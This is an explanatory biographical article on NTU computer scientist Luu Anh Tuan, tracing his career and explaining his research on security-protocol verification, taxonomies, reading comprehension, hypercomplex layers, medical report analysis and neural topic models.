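# Luu Anh Tuan: career and research of a language-technology professor at Nanyang Technological University

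## Who is Luu Anh Tuan, and what posts has he held?

Luu Anh Tuan is a computer scientist and associate professor in the College of Computing and Data Science at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers analyse and produce human language. His family name is Luu, which comes first in Vietnamese usage, but many of his papers use the Western order, Anh Tuan Luu. This variation makes his publications hard to count.

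On his current web page, Luu lists his interests as applications of large language models, robust and trustworthy AI, question answering, information extraction (finding names, events and relations in text) and graph neural networks, which learn from data laid out as points and links. In 2020, his page at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) still listed sentiment analysis and recommendation systems, but did not mention robustness or language models.

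NLP covers tasks such as translating a sentence, answering a question from a document and deciding whether a product review is favourable. Most current systems for these tasks use a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text, given the preceding words. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear gives the probability of the whole text. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to do this from very large amounts of text. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

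Neural networks work on numbers, so a network that processes text begins by turning each word into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Training adjusts these lists until words that appear in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "physician", have similar embeddings. Researchers also compute embeddings for whole sentences and documents, and often compare two embeddings by the angle between them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its own reports, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a model from scratch.

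### Degrees and first posts in Singapore

Luu received a master's degree in computer science from the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2011, according to Nanyang Technological University's staff listing and a short biography from A*STAR, Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research. He held an NUS research scholarship from 2008 to 2011, so he had probably been there since 2008. His earlier education is unclear, because he lists no first degree on either of his web pages and A*STAR's biography starts with the master's.

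In 2011 he moved to NTU's Centre for Advanced Information Systems as a research associate, a staff position below faculty rank. At NUS he had researched software that checks security protocols for flaws, but at NTU he began working on text. He also earned his doctorate at NTU, supported by an A*STAR scholarship for doctoral students from 2013 to 2016. He gives no starting date for the doctorate, but the scholarship dates suggest that he spent about two years on the staff before enrolling. The only prize he lists from this period is a 2013 Innovation Award from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry for a business analytics project.

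Luu names two doctoral supervisors, Siu Cheung Hui of NTU and See Kiong Ng, whom he places at NUS. Ng had a different employer for at least part of the period. The slides for the conference talk *Taxonomy Construction Using Syntactic Contextual Evidence* (Luu, Kim and Ng, 2014) give Ng's address as the Institute for Infocomm Research, which belongs to A*STAR. The agency was then paying Luu's scholarship and employing Ng, his future supervisor, and it would soon employ Luu as well. The third contributor, Jung-jae Kim, worked in the same NTU school as Luu and wrote several papers with him between 2012 and 2015, but Luu does not describe him as a supervisor. Hui first appears as a co-author on Luu's selected list in 2016.

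The sources disagree about Luu's doctorate. On his MIT page, he dated it to 2016 and gave the subject as computer engineering, as does A*STAR. On his current page, he gives 2017 and computer science, as does *Luu Anh Tuan*, a profile from VinUniversity, the Vietnamese university where he holds a second post. The 2014 slides list his department as NTU's School of Computer Engineering, so "computer engineering" probably follows the school's name and "computer science" describes the work.

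Luu may have finished in 2016 and received the degree in 2017. His scholarship ended and his next job began in 2016, which is consistent with either a 2016 or a 2017 degree. The thesis record would settle the year, but an ordinary web search does not find it, and Luu does not give the thesis title on either page. NTU's own repository is the remaining place to check.

From 2016 to 2018, Luu was a research scientist in Jian Su's NLP group at the Institute for Infocomm Research. During that time he continued to publish with Hui at NTU, mostly on neural networks for question answering and related tasks.

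### MIT and the return to NTU

In 2018 Luu moved to MIT as a postdoctoral fellow. He joined the NLP group at the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Regina Barzilay supervised him. A*STAR awarded him a postdoctoral fellowship the same year, which very likely paid for his stay, although neither Luu nor the agency says so. His projects there ranged from generating questions about a text to reading the scans of lung-cancer patients.

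Luu gives the MIT period as 2018 to 2020. He does not give the month he joined the NTU faculty, but the best available estimate is between the last weeks of 2020 and some point in 2021. His MIT page, where the last news item is dated 22 November 2020, still described him as a postdoctoral fellow. He may have joined NTU earlier, since academics often leave an old web page up for a while after they move. The earliest research grants on his current page all begin in 2021. One is S$150,000 for work on knowledge graphs, listed as "NTU SUG", the university's abbreviation for a start-up grant, which universities give new faculty members to hire their first students and buy equipment.

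He came back as an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The evidence for that rank is the biographical note in his NTU staff listing, which still gives the old title below his current one, associate professor. He was promoted in September 2025 with tenure, meaning a permanent post, after between four and five years on the faculty. His group is called the NTU AI Language Lab.

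### The post at VinUniversity

Luu is also Chief Operating Officer of the Center for AI Research at VinUniversity, a private non-profit university that the Vietnamese conglomerate Vingroup founded in 2019. VinUniversity says he contributes to research strategy, talent development and international collaboration, with an emphasis on AI that is trustworthy and "locally grounded". The profile lists his NTU professorship first, so the post in Vietnam appears to be in addition to his work in Singapore.

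VinUniversity gives no start date for the post. Its profile lists him as an associate professor and includes papers from the last conferences of 2025, so it was written or revised after his September promotion, but he could have held the post for some time by then. Luu's own web page, which has news up to January 2026, does not mention the post.

It is unclear whether the appointment is connected with an agreement between NTU and VinUniversity. The two universities exchanged a memorandum of understanding on 13 March 2025. According to the press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *VinUniversity and NTU Singapore to establish a strategic, comprehensive and long-term alliance* (2025), it provides for faculty exchanges and secondments and for joint research centres, with AI among the subjects. Luu's management post at a VinUniversity research centre would fit that description, but the release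 does not name him, and his VinUniversity profile does not mention the agreement. The appointment could as easily have come before the agreement or have been unrelated to it.

### Editing and conference work

NLP researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which select papers by peer review much as journals do in other fields. An area chair handles a batch of submissions, recruits or supervises the reviewers, and recommends which papers to accept. A senior area chair oversees several area chairs.

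Luu rose quickly from reviewer to senior area chair. From 2017 to 2019 he was a reviewer on the programme committees for meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), the two main venues in his field. In February 2020, while still a postdoctoral fellow, he accepted an invitation to be senior area chair for question answering at that year's EMNLP. He has been an area chair for both conferences every year from 2021 to 2025. He later became an area chair for the large machine-learning conferences as well: NeurIPS from 2023, ICLR from 2024 and ICML in 2025.

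He also handles submissions as an action editor for the journal *Computational Linguistics* and for ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared system for reviewing conference papers. "Action editor" is Luu's own term for these positions, which VinUniversity calls associate editorships. He has been a guest editor for *Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* and is a standing reviewer for three other journals.

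### How many papers, and how many citations?

VinUniversity credits Luu with more than 140 peer-reviewed papers. This is consistent with dblp, a free bibliography of computer science, which in February 2026 listed 22 journal articles and 129 conference papers under *Anh Tuan Luu*. It also listed 130 preprints, which are manuscripts that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Many of these are earlier versions of the journal and conference papers, so adding all three figures would count some papers twice.

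Most of this output is recent. Of the 129 conference papers, 34 date from 2019 or earlier. The remaining 95 break down as follows.

| Year | Conference papers in dblp |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 10 |
| 2023 | 19 |
| 2024 | 34 |
| 2025 | 25 |

The drop in 2025 is at least partly due to timing. Luu lists three papers at NeurIPS 2025, which took place in December, and dblp had not yet added any of them to its conference entries. The steep rise before that is to be expected of a professor whose students have begun to publish, and it is weak evidence of how much of each paper is Luu's own work. The count may also include one or two papers by someone else with the same name. A 2023 conference paper on analysing blockchain data could well be one, since its two co-authors appear nowhere else among his recent publications.

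His citations are harder to establish, especially because his name appears in two forms. Rankless, a website that displays figures from the open research catalogue OpenAlex, lists him as two people. In copies of the profiles from September 2025, *Anh Tuan Luu* had 53 papers with 435 citations, and *Luu Anh Tuan* had 23 papers with 329. Both profiles are clearly his in large part, since Hui and Yi Tay, his most frequent co-author before 2020, are among the leading collaborators in each. Barzilay is among them only in the second. A search for just one form of the name would miss much of his work.

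Adding the two profiles gives 76 papers and 764 citations, but that total isn't usable either. Seventy-six papers is about half the number dblp lists, and Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. Both lower the citation count. The first profile may also include other people's work, which would raise the count, because it assigns ten papers to electrical and electronic engineering and names collaborators who are absent from Luu's own selected list. For a full list of publications, Luu refers readers to Google Scholar, which has much broader coverage and would normally show a far higher citation count for the same person.

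## What did he research before he led a group?

As a master's student at NUS, Luu studied security protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages that computers use to prove their identities or agree on a secret key. Even a three-line protocol can contain a serious flaw, because an attacker can combine messages from several sessions in ways the designer did not foresee.

### Security protocols at NUS

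His tool, SeVe, relies on model checking. The user describes what each participant in the protocol does, and the tool adds an intruder who controls the network. The intruder can intercept, block, replay and forge messages, but can decrypt a message only with the right key. Software then checks every sequence of steps that the participants and the intruder can produce together, and displays any that breaks a stated requirement as a counterexample. The search looks for faults in how a protocol uses encryption and assumes the encryption itself is unbreakable.

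Luu, in *Modeling and verifying security protocols using PAT approach*, demonstrated the method on the Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978, in which two parties, Alice and Bob, prove their identities to each other. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Each also makes up a nonce, a random number for a single session. A correct run has three steps:

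1. Alice encrypts her name and her nonce with Bob's key and sends them to Bob.
2. Bob encrypts her nonce and his own with Alice's key and sends both back.
3. Alice encrypts Bob's nonce with Bob's key and returns it.

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so Alice takes the return of her nonce as proof that she has reached him. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when his own nonce comes back.

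Luu specified that in every run, Bob can complete a session apparently with Alice only if Alice started one with him. The search found a run that breaks this rule. Alice starts an ordinary session with the intruder, who is a registered user of the network. The intruder decrypts her first message, re-encrypts the contents with Bob's key and sends them to Bob under Alice's name. The intruder cannot read Bob's reply, which is encrypted for Alice, but forwards it to her. She finds her nonce in it, as expected, and returns Bob's nonce encrypted with the intruder's key. The intruder decrypts the nonce and sends it to Bob, who concludes that he has been talking to Alice.

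The computer scientist Gavin Lowe had published this attack in the 1990s, so Luu's example tested the method and did not reveal a new flaw. SeVe was easier to use than the underlying model checker, PAT, which came from the same NUS group and needed a detailed program for every participant, including an especially complicated one for the intruder. SeVe takes a short description in near-textbook notation and generates the intruder automatically. According to Luu, this cut the time needed to describe a protocol from about a day to a few minutes. He had not yet tried it on large commercial protocols.

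Luu, Sun and colleagues extended SeVe to electronic voting in *Automated Verifying Anonymity and Privacy Properties of Security Protocols*. Everyone knows the candidates' names, so the secret is which one a voter chose. SeVe checks whether an observer could notice any difference if the voter had chosen someone else. It tests three requirements. Anonymity means outsiders cannot learn the vote. Receipt freeness means voters cannot prove their choice to a vote buyer even if they want to. Coercion resistance means they still cannot prove it when the buyer prepares the messages for them to send. The team tested protocols by Fujioka, Okamoto and Lee and their co-authors.

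| Voting protocol | Anonymity | Receipt freeness | Coercion resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujioka | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Okamoto | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Lee | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Earlier researchers had analysed the same protocols mostly by hand. SeVe took less than a second for each check, although the models were small and the largest search covered 2,594 states.

### Hierarchies of terms

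One of Luu's first papers at NTU, with Jung-jae Kim in 2012, was about improving search queries for PubMed, a database of medical literature. His doctoral work was on taxonomies, which are hierarchies of terms linked by relations such as "a dog is a mammal" and "a mammal is an animal". A search engine with a taxonomy can return a document about dogs to someone who searched for mammals. Writing a taxonomy by hand is slow, so researchers try to extract the relations from documents.

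The phrase "mammals such as dogs" is good evidence that a dog is a kind of mammal, but many correct pairs of terms never occur in a phrase like that. Luu's papers added other kinds of evidence. In 2014 he, Kim and See Kiong Ng used syntactic context, meaning the grammatical surroundings of a term. "Dog" and "animal", for example, can both be the object of "feed". In 2015 the three considered how trustworthy each source text was, as well as synonyms and contrasting terms. If "hound" is a synonym of "dog", a sentence that calls hounds mammals is also evidence that dogs are mammals.

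*Utilizing Temporal Information for Taxonomy Construction* (Luu, Hui and Ng, 2016) addresses relations that go out of date, as "Pluto is a planet" did in 2006. Its method gives less weight to evidence from older documents, so a user can update a taxonomy without rebuilding it. The paper reports gains of up to 7% to 20% in F-measure over the best earlier methods. The F-measure combines the proportion of proposed relations that are correct with the proportion of correct relations that the method finds.

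Luu was first author of all three papers and of a fourth, in 2016, which used a neural network to learn embeddings for the terms. The second author of the 2016 paper was Yi Tay, then at NTU. On the papers they wrote together over the next three years, Tay was first author and Luu was second.

### Reading comprehension with Yi Tay

Luu's selected list up to 2020 contains 28 conference papers. Tay is first author of 24 of them, including 16 from 2018, and Siu Cheung Hui is a co-author of all 24. These 24 papers deal with question answering, sentiment, sarcasm and recommendation, among other subjects. Luu marks six of them as equal contributions by Tay and himself. For the other 18 he gives only the order of names, so his share in them is unclear. He also lists first place in the diagram track and second place in the text track of a 2017 textbook question-answering challenge.

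Many of these models use attention, a way of relating the words of two texts. Suppose a model has to answer a question from a passage. For each passage word, it compares the word's embedding with the embedding of each question word and scores how well they match. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the question words' embeddings. This average gives the passage word a second list of numbers, which summarises the part of the question most relevant to that word.

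Tay, Luu and colleagues (2018) introduced DecaProp, a neural network that finds where the answer to a question starts and ends in a passage, in *Densely Connected Attention Propagation for Reading Comprehension*. A neural network works in layers, each of which takes the output of the previous one. Most reading models of the time compared passage and question only at the same depth, for example after two layers of processing on each side. DecaProp compares every layer of the passage with every layer of the question, which makes nine comparisons when each side has three layers. Nine comparisons would normally add so many numbers to every word that the network would become unwieldy, so DecaProp compresses each one to three numbers per word, or 27 in all. It passes these numbers straight to later layers, which also shortens the path by which training corrects the early ones.

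The team tested DecaProp on four sets of questions. For three of them, the score was F1, which here measures how much the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Dataset | Best earlier F1 | DecaProp F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA (news articles) | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| Quasar-T (factual questions, web text) | 40.9 | 46.9 |
| SearchQA (search results) | 56.6 | 70.8 |

The large gain on SearchQA depends partly on which model DecaProp is compared with. Against a different model, and under another scoring method used for that dataset, the gain was 8.3 points. On the fourth dataset, NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, DecaProp gained about five points on average across several measures.

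The team also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. On the NewsQA development questions, the full model scored 65.7. It scored 63.1 without the links between different depths, and 61.2 without any of the new connections. Adding a fourth layer, and so more connections, lowered the score to 63.3. On the development questions of SQuAD, the most popular dataset of the time, DecaProp scored 81.4, behind a rival, QANet, at 82.7. The team said it lacked the computing power to compete on the public leaderboard.

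### Layers with fewer weights

The collaborators next worked with Aston Zhang of Amazon on making networks smaller. Most of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in fully connected layers. Such a layer turns d input numbers into k output numbers by multiplying them by a matrix with k rows and d columns, and each entry in the matrix is a separate weight.

Tay, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Lightweight and Efficient Neural Natural Language Processing with Quaternion Networks*, replaced this operation with the multiplication of quaternions, numbers that have four parts. Multiplying two quaternions takes 16 products, but the four numbers in the first quaternion are each used four times, so a layer built this way needs a quarter of the usual weights. On film reviews from IMDb, a small quaternion network with 100,000 weights judged sentiment correctly 83.9% of the time,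 against 82.6% for an ordinary network with 400,000. Accuracy was sometimes lower with quaternions. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, it fell from 86.2% to 85.4%.

Quaternions fix the saving at a factor of four, and the related number systems with ready-made multiplication rules have 8 or 16 parts. Zhang, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fully-Connected Layers with Quaternions*, removed this restriction by letting training find the multiplication rule. They build the weight matrix H as a sum of n terms:

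H = A₁ ⊗ S₁ + A₂ ⊗ S₂ + … + Aₙ ⊗ Sₙ

Each A is a small matrix with n rows and n columns, and each S has k/n rows and d/n columns. The sign ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of A with a copy of S multiplied by that entry. For example, a 4 by 4 A and a 128 by 128 S produce a 512 by 512 matrix. Quaternion multiplication is the special case in which n is 4 and the A matrices contain only 0, 1 and −1 in a set pattern. The new layer also learns those entries during training. The user can choose any n that divides both k and d.

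The S matrices have kd/n weights in total, and the A matrices have n³. An ordinary 512 by 512 layer has 262,144 weights. With n = 4, the new layer has 65,536 + 64 = 65,600, just over a quarter as many. With n = 8, it has 33,280.

In translation tests, an ordinary Transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) had 44 million weights, and the version with n = 4 had 11 million. The smaller one scored slightly higher from English to Vietnamese (29.13 against 28.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation), but lower from German to English (35.53 against 36.68) and from English to Indonesian (44.13 against 47.40). It beat a quaternion network of the same size on six of seven language pairs, which is the best evidence that learning the rule was worthwhile. Raising n to 16 lowered the Indonesian score to 33.48. The layer saved memory but not training time, as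 100 training steps took 7.92 seconds with n = 4 and 7.61 with the ordinary network.

The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2021, one of eight that programme chairs Titov, Murray and colleagues announced from 860 papers. Luu was the fifth of seven authors, and the paper does not state what each contributed, so the award shows little about his own work. The paper lists him at VinAI Research, a Vietnamese laboratory, and VinAI's copy of the announcement describes him as a research scientist there. His ties to AI research in Vietnam therefore go back to at least early 2021.

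### Questions and medical reports at MIT

At MIT, Luu worked on generating a question from a given passage and answer, the reverse of reading comprehension. In *Capturing Greater Context for Question Generation*, Luu, Shah and Barzilay (2019) aimed to use the whole passage. Most earlier systems used only the sentence containing the answer, but about 30% of the human-written questions in SQuAD depend on information beyond a single sentence. Luu and Darsh Shah contributed equally.

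One of their examples is a passage about the broadcaster ABC, in which the answer is "1985", the year when "this unit was dissolved". The unit's name is elsewhere in the passage. A first round of attention finds words directly related to the answer, and the resulting question refers only to "this unit". A second round compares the passage with the first round's results and identifies the name, so the question becomes "when was the abc motion pictures dissolved?"

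On SQuAD, the second round raised the BLEU score from 14.52 to 17.76, but a third lowered it to 12.87 because it spread the attention over too many words. The best earlier system had scored 17.55, so the improvement over previous work was small. The improvement was larger on NewsQA's long articles, from 11.06 to 12.36. Four English speakers also rated the naturalness of 100 sample questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The model averaged 3.68, a 2017 system 3.36 and human writers 4.06. The raters agreed only slightly better than chance, so these averages are weak evidence.

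Luu's medical project also used text. Cancer trials judge whether a drug is working by RECIST, a set of rules for measuring tumours on successive scans. Applying the rules to large numbers of past patients is laborious. In *Deep Learning to Estimate RECIST in Patients with NSCLC*, Arbour, Luu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the result from radiologists' written reports. The network did not process the scans themselves, although the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Predicting the Response to Immunotherapy* lists the study under "radiomics", the analysis of medical images. The patients had non-small-cell lung cancer and were taking drugs that block PD-1, a brake on the immune system. The team trained the model on one group of patients and tested it on two others. The study first appeared online in 2020, and Luu's list marks him, Kathryn Arbour of Memorial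 Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Jia Luo as equal contributors.

Arbour, Luu and colleagues presented a preliminary version of the study, *ml-RECIST*, at a 2019 cancer conference, using 2,753 reports from 453 patients. They trained a four-layer network on about 80% of the patients and compared its output with radiologists' RECIST readings. For the remaining patients, its accuracy was 84% for tumours that shrank or disappeared, 80% for stable disease and 90% for disease that got worse. It was right 86% of the time about whether the disease had progressed at any point, and 72% of the time about the exact date. The final study's figures differ because it added a second test group.

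### What became of the designs

DecaProp and the question generator started with ready-made embeddings for single words. They had to learn how words combine from their training questions, which numbered at most about 100,000 per dataset. A pretrained language model learns this beforehand from far more text. Google released BERT, an influential early example, in October 2018, and Tay and colleagues already noted in the DecaProp paper the following month that pretraining was very effective. Fine-tuning a pretrained model soon became the normal approach to reading comprehension, so there was much less reason to design a new arrangement of attention for each task. DecaProp is now mainly of historical interest, although attention is central to BERT and to current large language models.

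The hypercomplex layer fitted the new approach better. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, lists the paper on it with two later ones from 2021. One extends the idea to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. The other, *Compacter*, uses it in adapters, small layers that researchers add to a pretrained model and train while leaving the rest unchanged. Adapters are useful because they have few weights, and the hypercomplex layer reduces that number further.

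Researchers kept working on the cancer task after they had moved to other networks. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of Oncologic Outcomes from Structured Radiology Reports* (Fink, Kades and colleagues, 2022) described a model for estimating tumour response from German reports, and its catalogue entry lists BERT among the keywords. Riaz, Ashraf and colleagues extended the task beyond lung cancer, using reports on patients with solid tumours who joined trials at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute between 2004 and 2022.

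## What has his NTU group studied, and who did the work?

Between 2021 and 2024, Luu's group at NTU published ten works on topic models, including a survey and a software toolkit. Topic models find recurring themes in a collection of unlabelled documents. Xiaobao Wu, now a research fellow in the group, is first author of eight of the works, and Thong Nguyen is first author of the other two. Luu is last author of nine, the usual position for a supervisor in this field.

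### What a topic model does

Suppose a local newspaper wants to sort its old articles. A topic model receives each article as a list of word counts, without the word order. The user also chooses the number of topics, here two. If the newspaper used only five different words, the model might return this table of probabilities:

| | match | goal | crowd | oven | flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
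| Topic 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

It also returns the mix of topics in each article. A report on a cake sale at a football ground might be 30% topic 1 and 70% topic 2. The predicted share of "oven" among the article's words is then 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. Training compares such predictions with the real counts and adjusts both sets of numbers. The model does not name the topics, so a reader has to look at the top words in each and decide that topic 1 is about football and topic 2 is about baking.

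No answer key exists for the right topics. As Wu, Nguyen and Luu explain in *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024), researchers mostly rely on two measures, coherence and diversity. Coherence is high when a topic's top words tend to occur together in a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. One common version, NPMI, scores a pair of words a and b as follows, where p is the proportion of passages that contain them:

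NPMI = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a, b)

If "flour" occurs in 50 of 1,000 passages, "oven" in 40 and both in 20, the score is 0.59. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in only about two passages and score 0. A newer measure, C_V, checks how closely each top word's NPMI scores with the others match the pattern for the whole topic.

Diversity is the proportion of top words that belong to only one topic. In the example, the top three words are "match, goal, crowd" for one topic and "oven, flour, crowd" for the other. Four of these six words appear in only one topic, so diversity is 0.67. The survey questions this measure because "apple" can properly belong to both a topic about fruit and one about companies.

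### Contrastive training

Thong Nguyen was at VinAI Research, a Vietnamese laboratory that Luu also had ties to, when the two wrote their first paper on topic models. In *Contrastive Learning for Neural Topic Model* (2021), they trained a model to give similar documents similar mixes of topics.

Their method makes two altered copies of every document. It first ranks the document's words by tf-idf, a score that is high for words that are frequent in this document and rare in others. The positive copy has new counts for the 15 lowest-ranked words, so its subject stays the same. The negative copy has new counts for the 15 highest-ranked words, which blurs the subject. The replacement counts come from the model's own attempt to reconstruct the document. Training then increases this quantity:

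log [exp(z·z⁺) / (exp(z·z⁺) + β exp(z·z⁻))]

Here z is the list of topic weights for the original, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists for the positive and negative copies. The dot in z·z⁺ means multiplying entries in the same position and adding the results, which gives a large number when the two lists agree. The weight β sets how strongly the negative copy counts.

With 50 topics, coherence (NPMI) rose from 0.324 for the best earlier model to 0.334 on 20 Newsgroups, a set of about 18,000 online discussion posts. It rose from 0.182 to 0.197 on IMDb film reviews and from 0.451 to 0.497 on Wikipedia articles. Removing the positive copies lowered the 20 Newsgroups score to 0.320, below the earlier best, while removing the negative copies lowered it only to 0.331.

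### Topics that collapse into each other

High coherence is of little use if a topic model finds the same topic many times. On IMDb reviews, an earlier model, NSTM, produced many topics made up of words such as "just", "even", "really" and "come". Wu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Neural Topic Modeling with Embedding Clustering Regularization*, traced the problem to very common words. Many neural topic models give each topic an embedding in the same space as the word embeddings. Predicting common words well reduces a model's error fastest, so training pulls most topic embeddings towards those words. The team tested this explanation by removing words found in more than a tenth of the documents, instead of only those found in more than half, and NSTM's topic diversity on 20 Newsgroups rose from 0.435 to 0.620.

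Their model, ECRTM, keeps the usual reconstruction error and adds a second term to minimise:

L = L(reconstruction) + λ Σⱼ Σₖ ‖wⱼ − tₖ‖² πⱼₖ

For every pair of word embedding wⱼ and topic embedding tₖ, the double sum adds the squared distance between them multiplied by πⱼₖ, the amount of word j that the model assigns to topic k. λ sets the weight of the whole term. The amounts come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost when each warehouse's stock and each shop's order are fixed. Here, every word has the same stock and every topic must receive the same amount. With 5,000 words and 50 topics, each topic must receive the equivalent of 100 words, so the topics cannot all settle around the same few words.

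Giving each topic a fixed share of the words turned out to be necessary. An ordinary clustering method left the topics bunched together, and a version that pushed each word towards a single topic left most topics with no words. ECRTM uses these strict assignments only to spread the topics out. It calculates the final word probabilities separately, so a word can still belong to several topics.

The team compared ECRTM with LDA (the standard probabilistic model since 2003), direct clustering of word embeddings, and six neural models (WLDA, DVAE, ETM, HyperMiner, NSTM and WeTe). The table gives results for 50 topics, with coherence measured by C_V. The best earlier scores come from different models.

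| Dataset | Best earlier coherence | ECRTM coherence | Best earlier diversity | ECRTM diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.395 | 0.431 | 0.949 | 0.964 |
| IMDb | 0.368 | 0.393 | 0.931 | 0.974 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.878 | 0.985 |
| AG News | 0.419 | 0.466 | 0.945 | 0.961 |

WeTe was close to ECRTM on diversity in three of the four datasets, but its coherence was lower. With 100 topics, NSTM was slightly more coherent than ECRTM on AG News (0.421 against 0.416).

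The new term also lowered the model's coherence on 20 Newsgroups from 0.461 to 0.431, but without it the model's diversity was only 0.548. A model can raise its average coherence by repeating a few good topics, so neither score is very informative alone.

### FASTopic

In the group's next comparison, ECRTM took about five to 21 minutes to train, depending on the collection. *FASTopic* (Wu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cut this to about a minute or less by removing the networks that encode and rebuild each document.

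FASTopic begins with document embeddings from a pretrained Transformer and leaves them unchanged. It learns only the topic embeddings, the word embeddings and a weight for each topic and word. One transport plan moves weight from documents to topics, and the amounts leaving a document become its mix of topics, θ. A second plan moves weight from topics to words and gives the word probabilities, β. Unlike in ECRTM, the deliveries need not be equal, since some themes really are more common than others. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

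L(reconstruction) = −(1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ · log(βθᵢ)

L(transport) = the total cost of both plans

N is the number of documents, and xᵢ holds the word counts of document i. The product βθᵢ is calculated as it was for "oven" in the newspaper example. The cost of moving weight between two embeddings is again their squared distance. When the team replaced the transport plans with a simpler formula based only on distance, the topics collapsed, and topic diversity on 20 Newsgroups fell from 0.983 to 0.391.

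The comparison covered six collections and eight other models: LDA, matrix factorisation (NMF), BERTopic, CombinedTM, GINopic, ProGBN, HyperMiner and ECRTM. BERTopic, a popular tool that clusters document embeddings, was usually the fastest of the older neural models.

| Collection | Coherence: ECRTM | Coherence: FASTopic | Seconds: ECRTM | Seconds: BERTopic | Seconds: FASTopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
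| 20 Newsgroups | 0.431 | 0.426 | 365 | 34 | 11 |
| New York Times | 0.433 | 0.437 | 275 | 35 | 13 |
| Web of Science | 0.438 | 0.457 | 290 | 35 | 12 |
| NeurIPS papers | 0.415 | 0.422 | 288 | 56 | 18 |
| ACL papers | 0.409 | 0.420 | 325 | 67 | 60 |
| Wikipedia | 0.425 | 0.439 | 1,270 | 114 | 51 |

FASTopic is much faster but only slightly more coherent, and on Web of Science ECRTM was still ahead with 75 or 100 topics. FASTopic had a clearer advantage when the team used each document's topic mix to predict its category. On 20 Newsgroups it was right 60% of the time, against 48% for ECRTM and LDA. The pretrained embeddings probably explain part of this advantage, but they cannot explain all of it, because CombinedTM and BERTopic also use such embeddings and scored 45% and 30%.

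### Later tests by other researchers

Researchers elsewhere have confirmed some of these results and found a weakness with short texts. In *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026), Li, Abaskohi and colleagues compared eight existing models. They measured purity, which is high when documents with the same main topic also have the same human label. FASTopic had the highest purity on 20 Newsgroups, 0.416. On short Stack Overflow texts, it scored only 0.171, compared with 0.307 for the best model, and many of FASTopic's topics overlapped. ECRTM had the lowest score on those texts, 0.062, although it had done well on the short texts in its own paper. The comparison left out TSCTM, which Wu, Luu and Xinshuai Dong designed for short texts in 2022.

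Li and colleagues also trained the models to predict the words that a small language model rated as good labels for a document, instead of the document's actual words. With this target, ProdLDA, a simple design from 2017, reached a purity of about 0.7 to 0.8 on Stack Overflow, and FASTopic reached about 0.5. On short texts, a better training target therefore mattered more than the group's more elaborate designs.

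In *Retrieving Patristic References and Modelling Topics in Bullinger's Reformation Correspondence*, Pickartz, Schaer and Ströbel (2026) found another limit when they applied FASTopic to 11,858 letters to and from the Zurich reformer Heinrich Bullinger. The topics were distinct, and one about troops peaked during the Schmalkaldic War of 1546–1547. But a letter's strongest topic had an average weight of only about 0.06, close to the 0.05 that an even split among 20 topics would give. The researchers had hoped to use the topics to improve searches but gave up the idea. The topics' vocabulary also changed considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting values.

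This does not directly contradict the word "stable" in FASTopic's full title. The original stability tests varied the number of topics, documents and words, and the scores mostly held up. Getting the same topics from repeated runs is a different kind of stability. The claim that FASTopic works well without tuning looks weaker, since *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), a study of conservative discussion on Truth Social and Reddit, adjusted one of FASTopic's settings to make the results steadier.

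Wu and his colleagues also built models for topics that change over time, form hierarchies or span several languages, and collected their tools in a package called TopMost. Luu's selected list has no topic-model papers from 2025 or 2026.

### Position in a graph

Vijay Prakash Dwivedi, who finished his doctorate in 2024, worked on graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and the links between them. In the graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. The network gives each node an embedding and repeatedly updates it with information from the node's neighbours.

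This procedure can miss the shape of the whole graph. For example, a ring of six identical nodes differs from a pair of three-node rings, but every node in both graphs has two identical neighbours. Every node therefore gets the same embedding, and the network cannot tell the graphs apart. Adding information about position solves the problem, since a three-step walk can return to its starting node in a ring of three but not in a ring of six. In *Graph Neural Networks with Learnable Structural and Positional Representations* (ICLR 2022), Dwivedi, Luu, Thomas Laurent, Yoshua Bengio and Xavier Bresson studied how a network can learn such information. The paper is the only one from ICLR 2022 on Luu's list, so it very likely earned the student-paper certificate he records for that conference.

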